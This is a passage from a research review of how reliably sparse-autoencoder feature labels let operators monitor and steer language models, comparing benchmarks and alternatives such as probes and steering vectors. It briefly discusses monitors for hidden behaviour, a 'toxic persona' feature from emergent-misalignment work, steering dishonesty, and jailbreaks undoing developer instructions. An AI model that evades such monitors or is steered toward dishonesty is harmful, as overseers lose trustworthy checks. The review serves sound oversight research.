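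A label may be only one of several that fit the examples. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001", with the half-wrong explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the simulation scores for its neuron explanations from ten passages each, five top-activating and five random. The top-activating passages all contain "2000", so the scoring can detect the mistake only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random passages will is about 0.5%. Otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score. Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether other Italian dishes count.

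Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, therefore call a feature interpretable only if it meets two conditions. It has to be reliably active when the concept is in the text, and changing it has to change the concept in the output. For a feature labelled "coffee", this gives four possibilities:

| | Turning it up produces text about coffee | Turning it up does something else |
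|---|---|---|
| **Active on text about coffee** | works as a monitor and as a control handle | works as a monitor, but steering with it fails |
| **Active on other text** | works as a control handle, but a monitor gives false alarms | the label is wrong on both counts |

A detection or fuzzing score tests a label only against when the feature fires, so it can't show whether steering with the feature has the labelled effect. An operator who keeps only high-scoring features will keep some that are useless for steering and discard some that would work well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features whose labels fit the input well were relatively ineffective for steering.

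### A test on the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested both conditions systematically before the large SAE catalogues existed. They used the neurons of GPT-2 XL, for which OpenAI had published about 300,000 explanations written by GPT-4. For the first part of the test, they drew 300 explanations at random from the only about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, so these were among the explanations that scored best on OpenAI's own measure.

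In this observational part, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted an explanation and write a sentence around each. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. Explanations with higher simulation scores did no better (the correlation was −0.1), although the sample included only scores above 0.8, which left little room for a correlation.

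Some of the errors were systematic. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", but not on weekdays without "on" before them. Another, whose explanation was small or minor changes, was just as active on "drastic" and "enormous".

The second part tested for causal effects by swapping neuron values between prompts. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers record a neuron's value on the same prompt with the year 2000, then substitute that value when they run the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They tested groups of neurons whose explanations concerned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. The six concepts covered 27% of all the explanations, and each had two tasks, such as converting miles into kilometres or naming a country's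 capital.

Neurons chosen by the score of their explanation changed the model's answers about as often as neurons chosen at random. Only the explanations about numbers did better than chance. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the concept's words in the test prompts, without using the explanations, worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

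That last result complicates the objection, because activity measured directly on the task was a good guide to effects. A correlation with the input can therefore be some evidence about causes. Activity lost much of its value as a guide when it was described in words, and more accurate descriptions might have preserved some of that value. However, Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron could change the model's answer, which is the kind of control that a catalogue with one label per unit would lead users to expect.

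GPT-2 XL is also a small, old model, and its neurons are the mixed units that SAEs are supposed to replace. A supporter of feature control could accept all these numbers and still expect SAE features to do better.

### Repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on an open model

Ronge and colleagues, at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology, repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations of SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B, because they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals. They used automated labels from Neuronpedia and SAEs from Llama Scope, which has one SAE with about 33,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

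The basic results held up. A feature at layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Across sixteen test sentences, it was more active the more closely the sentence concerned coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee when the feature was turned up. Steering also worked with more abstract features. With a feature for regret and sadness turned up, the model wrote that the best thing that had ever happened to the narrator was "the day I lost my sight".

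Other labels were inaccurate. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffins". It was inactive on a passage about a barista, because the model treats "coffee" as its own token. When the researchers turned the feature down on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another label, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was too narrow, since the feature was also active on photographic exposure. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

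Activation also depended on context that the labels did not mention. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", whether the drink was coffee or poison.

A search of this catalogue for coffee returns over 150 features across the 32 layers. Five of them are at layer 18, and Ronge and colleagues tried to tell these apart by their labels. They wrote ten matching terms for each label, such as "barista" and "latte art" for the one about cafés and coffee culture. After rescaling, the feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five sets of terms. This may be a harmless result of splitting one concept among several features, but it gives an operator little basis for choosing between them.

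Identical labels didn't guarantee similar effects either. Three features at different layers have exactly the label "references to coffee", and Ronge and colleagues steered with each of them on the prompt about a favourite drink:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margarita, then coffee drinks | margarita | margarita |
| 5 | "coffee" over and over, without grammar | fluent text about coffee | margarita |
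| 10 | strings of coffee words | fluent text about coffee | fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | fragments | strings of "shops", "grounds", "beans" and "break" | fluent text about coffee |

The layer 29 feature, which responds to coffins, belongs in the lower left of the earlier table, at least on this prompt, because its label describes its activity badly and its effect fairly well. The layer 19 feature was active on coffee words, as its label suggests, but at high strength it produced words that often follow "coffee". At a strength of 20, the model gave its favourite drink as "a cup of black, with a bit of cream", and the word "coffee" appeared only at the end of the passage. One would expect this from a feature that mainly helps predict what comes next.

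The columns are not strictly comparable, because the same steering strength can change the model's activations by a different amount for each feature. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the lengths of the decoder directions ranged from 0.87 to 2.14 in a larger SAE from the same suite. Ronge and colleagues also observed that coffee features were more strongly active in deeper layers, so a strength of 5 may be a bigger disturbance at layer 6 than at layer 29. Differences in scale could explain why the features start to work at different strengths, but not why one produces "coffee" and another "shops" and "beans".

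Across their examples, steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and often did little in late ones. Strength could also matter. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. That result may be noise, because every steering example is a single continuation of 70 tokens, and a strength of 1 often changed the model's wording without affecting the topic. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have helped to separate the feature's effect from noise.

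Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their examples don't establish a failure rate. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a cause for concern in safety-critical uses, which is a reasonable warning against trusting any single label.

### A toy model in which the right answers are known

When steering with a feature of a real model fails, it is hard to tell whether the label is wrong, the feature mixes several concepts, or the operator chose a bad strength. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the independent researcher Bal avoided this problem by building a toy model whose true concepts are known. The model takes 32 numbers, each standing for one invented concept and usually zero, compresses them into 8, and is trained to rebuild the original 32. It learned to represent 22 of the concepts well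 and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers.

Researchers commonly count a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder direction is close enough to the concept's true direction. Bal set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.90, ignoring the sign; a value of 1 means the directions are parallel. Bal also ran two causal tests. In the ablation test, the input contained only one concept. Bal set the matching feature to zero and divided the fall in that concept's output by the average change in the other concepts' outputs. This ratio is the *specificity*, and a value near 1 means the ablation affected unrelated concepts about as much as its target. In the steering test, Bal forced the feature on when the concept was absent from the input and measured the rise in the concept's output.

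Bal compared a good SAE, which keeps 4 features active at a time, with a deliberately poor one that keeps 13. In the good SAE, ablating the matching feature affected its target a median of about 169 times as much as it affected the other concepts. In the poor SAE, the median was exactly zero, because for 17 of the 22 concepts the closest feature was never active when the concept was present. The abstract presents this as 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar, but the paper's results show that most of the 17 were not close enough to pass. The paper names only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92.

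A second run, which controlled the computation more strictly, was a fairer test. The good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, and 2 of the matching features (9%) were never active for their concept. The poor SAE recovered 18, with 3 inactive (17%). Cosine similarity predicted ablation specificity well in the good SAE (correlation 0.86) but only moderately in the poor SAE (0.47).

All five inactive matches in the second run have the same cause. The toy model had stored some concepts in pairs, as opposite directions along one line, which saves space. The SAE learned a single feature for each line, and since its encoder passes on only positive values, the feature was active for one concept of the pair and never for the other. The feature was useless for monitoring the second concept, and ablating it had no effect. But subtracting its direction raised the second concept's output very precisely, with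 specificities between 143 and 310.

This proves that a feature can be useless for monitoring a concept and excellent for steering it. It is weaker evidence that the problem is common, because none of the five would have passed as recovered if Bal's count had taken the sign of the cosine into account, and because the toy model has no labels in words. The usual recovery measure is based on the decoder and can miss a failure to detect the concept, whereas label scores are based on activity and can miss a failure to influence the output.

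Bal warns against applying the percentages to language models, which have far more features, interactions across layers and tokens, and no list of true concepts to check against. The tests presented concepts one at a time, and each SAE in the second run was trained only once. The rates were unstable even within the toy setting. The poor SAE's configuration recovered only about one concept in nine in the first experiments, but 18 of 22 in the second run.

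Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated them from the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the 7 matching features was never active for its concept. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, so ablating a feature affected its own concept little more than the others. This result supports the general worry, but there were too few features and the estimated directions were too rough to give a usable rate.

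### Steering as the test of a label

Defenders of feature control can reply that a steering demonstration is itself a causal test. For each of their example features, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour. Ronge and colleagues use nearly the same two conditions. On this view, an automated label is a hypothesis that helps an operator find candidate features, and the operator confirms or rejects it by steering. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's later study of social bias described its labels in this way.

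The reply holds for features that someone has steered. Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge, which an argument about correlation can't refute. But published steering tests cover only a tiny, hand-picked fraction of the features in any catalogue. Templeton and colleagues say that their four main examples are "not intended to be a representative example of all features" and are meant to show that interpretable features exist. Ronge and colleagues have shown, with examples they also picked, that misleading labels exist. Both claims can be true, but an operator needs to know how often a label found by searching will work. Measuring that requires steering with a random sample of features and counting the failures.

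One successful demonstration may not be enough to confirm the label of even the feature tested. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" and had the model complete a sentence about a country in North Africa. The unsteered model named Algeria, while the steered one named Morocco and described Rabat and Casablanca. That result would meet the standard of most published examples. But the feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and when they amplified it on the prompt "My day starts", the model wrote about the morning and never mentioned Morocco.

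## The case for finding concepts with a catalogue and controlling them by simpler means

The catalogue may still be useful to an operator who can't rely on a label to predict a feature's effect. Some researchers would use it only to find out which concepts matter. They would then ask for a concept in a prompt, or collect examples of it and use them to train a probe to detect it or compute a *steering vector* to control it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the model's activations, and computing it doesn't require an SAE.

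### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have done badly when the researcher names the concept in advance and well when the researcher is trying to discover it. A researcher who wants to make a model more sycophantic already has the concept, while one who asks what makes readers click on a headline still has to find it, though it may be something as familiar as surprise.

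The headline question comes from a study led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In a second example, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, and the next line ended with "rabbit". Experiments that changed the features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

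Peng and colleagues point out that errors do less damage in this kind of work. A researcher with a hypothesis about protest can have the headlines marked for mentions of protest and compare the engagement figures, without using the SAE again. If the label was wrong, the hypothesis fails the test. A monitor or a steering intervention has no second check like this, so an unreliable feature directly makes it worse.

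In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, the researchers similarly used an SAE to find the "toxic persona" feature, but they could also correct the misaligned model by brief fine-tuning, without using the feature.

Peng and colleagues concede that results on known concepts are improving, and they do not rule out SAEs becoming useful there. Their distinction describes the results so far. Direct comparisons are needed to tell whether labelled features are worse at controlling known concepts.

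### A benchmark built from the catalogue's own labels

The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It uses the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer, it takes 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote. The concepts include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

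This choice makes AxBench a direct test of labels. To steer towards a concept with the SAE, the researchers added the decoder direction of the feature with that label, and a judge then looked for the concept in the output. Feature steering could score well only if features had the effects their labels name. The 2,000 sampled concepts also come close to a random sample, unlike the hand-picked demonstrations.

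The competing methods could not use the features, so GPT-4o mini wrote training material for each concept, consisting of 72 answers that contained the concept and 72 ordinary answers that did not. This cost less than one cent per concept. The simplest steering vector, the *difference in means*, is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. Other methods trained a probe or fine-tuned the model. For the prompting method, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction for the model to work the concept into its answers, even where it seemed out of place.

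Each steered model answered ten general requests per concept, at 14 steering strengths. Five requests served to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- does it contain the concept?
- is it related to the request?
- is it fluent?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings c, r and f:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f).

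One request was to explain natural selection, with the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model's answer was rated 1, 2 and 2, for a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The answer steered with the SAE feature was rated 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Another method produced a related and fairly fluent answer without the concept, rated 0, 2 and 1. An ordinary average would give it 1, but the harmonic mean gives it 0 because 1/c grows without limit as the concept rating c approaches zero, however good the other ratings are. A method therefore can't make up for a missing concept with good prose, or for nonsense by repeating the right word.

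The table gives average steering scores, from 0 to 2, and the AUC for detecting the concept in text. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts per layer) | 0.676 | – |
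| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources by training only a small number of added parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely.

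Labelled features scored an average of 0.165. An answer with no zero among its ratings scores at least 1, so if the average is taken over individual answers, at most one steered answer in six was even minimally acceptable on all three counts of containing the concept, relating to the request and being fluent. By the same arithmetic, at least 45% of the prompted answers passed. The prompts used the same labels, so vague labels alone can't explain the gap. The gap also widened with model size, as the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while the score for features stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 at every layer.

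Much of the problem with detection seems to come from the labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs usually had a good detector for the concept, but often under another label. Even these detectors were only about as good as counting words, which reached 0.914, though texts written by a language model may be unusually easy to sort by vocabulary.

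Better detectors were not better at steering. The features chosen with the examples scored slightly lower at steering than the labelled ones, and the linear probe, among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. These results, from hundreds of concepts, are evidence that detecting a concept and causing it are different properties. They also limit what AxBench can prove about "simpler means". Prompting and fine-tuning easily beat the labelled features, but difference in means beat them in only 59% of comparisons.

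Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen have since reported scores close to LoRA's with features they selected and labelled using examples.

### Why Golden Gate Claude worked

These scores seem to conflict with Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge so often that anyone could see the effect. Selection may explain the difference, since Anthropic's researchers hand-picked the bridge feature, while Wu and colleagues used whatever features the catalogue offered. A method that works very well for a few features and not at all for most would produce both results.

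The two tests also had different standards for success. Golden Gate Claude was memorable because it brought up the bridge when it was irrelevant. On AxBench, an answer to a question about natural selection that talks about the bridge instead gets a zero for relevance and therefore a zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that relevance ratings fell steadily as they steered harder, whatever the method, a loss that is acceptable in a demonstration but not in a product.

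The steering technique does not seem to explain the difference in results. Anthropic clamped its features while Wu and colleagues added theirs, but when Wu and colleagues tried clamping, it did worse on average, scoring 0.088. A mismatch between SAE and model is also an unlikely explanation. The SAEs for the 2B model came from its base version and those for the 9B model from its chat-tuned version, yet both gave similar results. Size may matter more, because the clamping score doubled from 0.062 on the 2B model to 0.123 on the 9B. Claude 3 Sonnet was probably much larger than either, though two small models are too few to establish a trend.

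The sample answer about natural selection suggests another way a feature can fail. Steered with the feature labelled as being about enjoyable experiences, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the variety of attendees, as if reporting on a conference. The label may describe part of what such reports have in common, while steering along the feature's direction makes the model write in the whole genre.

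### Probes against features

Features might suit monitoring better than steering, since their labels at least describe when they are active. But they may not help much, because an SAE computes them from the activation. They can't contain information that the activation lacks, and any classifier that uses them could in principle be rebuilt from the activation alone. Features can still help if they arrange the information so that a probe needs fewer or cleaner examples.

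In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for that advantage on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, front-page headlines or addresses in Manhattan. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task they found the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the activations themselves.

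If researchers try many SAEs and report the best test result, some SAE will look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples, or with as few as 5% of examples in one class. With up to half of the training labels wrong, the ordinary probe again did better in a direct comparison.

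Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute such results partly to comparisons with weak baselines. When their SAE probes used only the last token of a text, they beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to weight, the figure fell to 8.7%.

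These experiments test features rather than labels, because the researchers chose the features from examples. When they checked labels, they found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989). Its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the catalogue for Italy would have missed it.

Two of their findings also bear on the claim that SAEs are good for discovery. On a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature's predictions repeatedly differed from the official answers and were often correct when they did. A majority vote of three language models later cast doubt on 25% of the answers in a sample of 1,000. On a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature led the researchers to a flaw in the data. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

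They then found that ordinary probes could have revealed both problems, since a probe, like a feature, has top-activating examples that a person can read. This only somewhat weakens the argument of Peng and colleagues, because the researchers did find both problems through the SAE, and a probe gives one direction per task, while an SAE splits the same information into many features that can be examined separately. The single grammar feature also did considerably better than the ordinary probe on the sentences with wrong answers.

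### Features with random parts

The case for discovery also assumes that features reflect something in the model. Researchers usually support this by showing that an SAE reconstructs activations well and that its features get accurate labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE could do on both measures if part of it were never trained.

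They trained several versions of SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. In one, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's detectors stayed at theirs, and training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The results below are for SAEs with about 160 active features per token, and the reconstruction figures come from a different SAE design than the other results.

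| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

Label accuracy is a detection score like the one Paulo and colleagues use. The last row measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

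Their summary, that random baselines match trained SAEs, rests on the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is almost thirty times the typical chance overlap, so training can still shape the direction substantially. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts.

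A good detection score is weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept. Even with detectors fixed at random, almost a third of the features got labels that were right more than 70% of the time. Language is full of regularities, and among tens of thousands of arbitrary detectors, some will match a regularity that a person can name. This is not a serious problem for a researcher who only wants ideas about headlines, because those ideas are tested separately. But someone who wants to know what a model is planning needs experiments that change the features, as in the rabbit example.

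Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. This limits the use of SAEs for discovery in safety work, because a concept that nobody thought to look for may well be rare. The researchers present their results as criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

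### Learning a concept vector from labelled prompts

If the operator already knows the concept, the most developed alternative to a catalogue is to learn the concept's direction from labelled prompts. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Science*, 2026) does this with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine. The method needs as few as 64 prompts, each marked 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if not.

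At each layer, the algorithm trains a predictor f that estimates the mark for a new activation from the marks of similar training activations. Similarity depends on a distance,

distance(x, z)² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z),

where the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. At the start, M treats all directions alike. After training f, the algorithm measures how the prediction would change if each training activation x_i moved slightly. This is the gradient ∇f(x_i), and the algorithm combines the gradients into a new matrix:

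M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The distance now gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the prediction and ignores those that don't affect it. The algorithm trains f again with the new M and repeats the process a few times. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the prediction changes most. For example, if f depended only on the first number in the activation, M would have a single non-zero entry and the vector would be (1, 0, 0, …). The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) orients it to make activations with the concept point in the positive direction.

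The operator steers by adding a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations for every token. To detect the concept, a final classifier combines the readings from all layers. On HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting made-up answers, the classifier labelled 93.8% of examples correctly using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, got 65.2% when prompted to judge the same examples. This is a good argument for reading activations when labelled examples are available, as about 12,000 were here.

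The new algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, contributed less. Ordinary logistic regression, also combined across layers, reached 93.5% on HaluEval. On three other hallucination tests, the best version with a Recursive Feature Machine led the best version without one by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, and on two of them the lead was well within the margin of error. The comparison includes no SAE features, so it is stronger evidence for learning from labelled examples in general than for choosing that approach over a catalogue.

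Beaglehole and colleagues report successfully steering harmfulness, dishonesty, programming languages, Shakespearean English and other concepts, including some that earlier methods based on contrasting examples could not steer. They can also steer two concepts at once by adding their vectors, for instance to get dishonest answers in verse. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), by other researchers, uses the algorithm alongside difference in means, principal components and two kinds of regression.

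### When a prompt is no help

Supporters of feature control can object that prompting is an unfairly hard standard. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and working a given topic into an answer is an ordinary instruction. Peng and colleagues give this as the reason prompting does so well on AxBench. Steering has to produce the same result by changing the model's activations, which nobody trained the model to handle.

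A prompt also works only if the model follows it. Telling a model to be honest doesn't establish that it is, and a user can undo a developer's instructions with a jailbreak, which Wu and colleagues list among the reasons for wanting alternatives to prompting. The AxBench tasks also all involve adding a harmless concept to an answer. Safety work more often involves suppressing something, and a method's score for adding rental services to a conversation may be weak evidence of how well it removes deception.

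This objection applies to prompting but not to probes and steering vectors, which work on activations just as features do and don't need the model's cooperation. On AxBench, difference in means did somewhat better than labelled features, and ReFT-r1 did much better. Google DeepMind's test of detectors for harmful intent compared SAE features with ordinary probes, which are the relevant alternative for a monitor.

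The simpler methods need examples, and there may be none for a behaviour that a model hides or that nobody has yet imagined. A catalogue should help most in these cases. The operator would find a suspicious feature, read its label, have a language model write examples of the concept and train a vector on them. Wu and colleagues have shown that this can be done on a large scale, with steering vectors for about 16,000 of Neuronpedia's labels.

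But a vector made this way represents what the label says, which may not be what the feature detects. For the Italy feature, the procedure would produce a vector for the names of researchers, because that is what the label describes. An operator working with headlines would notice this mistake in the engagement figures, but one looking for a hidden behaviour may have nothing to check against. It would then be better to take the examples from passages that activate the feature than to base them on its label.

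## The case for choosing and labelling features by their effects

Several research teams think labelled features did badly on AxBench largely because Wu and colleagues chose them by labels that describe what activates them. These teams think a catalogue contains many features that steer well, and that an operator should find them by measuring what each feature does when steered, discarding those that do little, and naming the rest after their effects.

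OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature in roughly this way, but they had a known misbehaviour to test against. A general method has to be efficient enough to run on thousands of features that nobody has reason to suspect.

### An input score and an output score

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two such measurements, both of which use the *logit lens*. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a feature's decoder direction. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote if no later layer changed its effect, and the paper uses the top 20 as a description of the feature. For one late-layer feature of a Gemma 2 model, the top five are all variants of "hair".

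The *input score* measures whether the same tokens also activate the feature. The researchers take 20 to 100 passages from Neuronpedia on which the feature is strongly active and note the most active token in each:

input score = (noted tokens that are among the 20) / (all noted tokens).

The *output score* measures whether steering makes the model produce them. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature by ten times the activity of the most active feature. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now considers most likely, with rank r and probability p, and compute

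P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is then roughly the probability that steering gives to the feature's best token.

The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. When the researchers raised it moderately, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising it moderately had no visible effect, but raising it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

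Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all, and found few with both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between.

The scores may understate how often one label fits both a feature's activity and its effect, because the input score counts only exact matches between tokens. A feature that is active on "a cup of" and promotes "coffee" would get an input score of zero, although an operator might be content to call it a coffee feature. To some extent, the scores separate features that recognise the current word from features that predict the next one. One would expect the first kind in early layers and the second in late layers.

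The few features with two high scores are not ideal for steering either. One of them has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model write about "lenses". Similarly, in experiments by Ronge and colleagues, a feature labelled "references to coffee" produced "shops" and "beans".

### What the output score adds to steering

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. They steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text. Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping a random subset of the same size did not raise the average significantly, and the filter still helped when applied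 only to late-layer features. The test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

AxBench is more independent, since its judge looks for the concept named in the Neuronpedia label. These are the steering scores for the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
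| Labelled features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result. Compared with their own rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present in the rerun before any filtering. They suggest that the rerun differed from the original because they drew different test requests or because the judging model is inconsistent. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about small differences in AxBench scores.

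The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered features, because their average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the averages for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. If the concepts that passed are easier, the other methods might score higher on them too.

### Labels written from effects

Filtering features leaves the remaining labels unchanged, so the second half of the proposal is to write new ones. The 20 tokens from the logit lens are already a crude label of this kind, and writing them requires neither a corpus nor a language model. According to Arad and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) go further and argue for explaining a feature by both the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. One reason to include effects is that the usual labels, which are based on activity, don't help predict them. Arad and colleagues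 cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that such explanations have a weak negative correlation with a feature's causal role.

Token lists suit features that promote a particular word better than they suit abstract features, because no set of 20 tokens fully expresses regret or flattery. They may also miss what a feature does through later layers. Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds in the middle layers, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the "toxic persona" feature both came from a middle layer, and Ronge and colleagues found steering most effective there. A low output score shows only that steering did not produce the tokens on the feature's own list, so the filter could discard a feature that has a strong effect of another kind.

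### Do better labels go with better steering?

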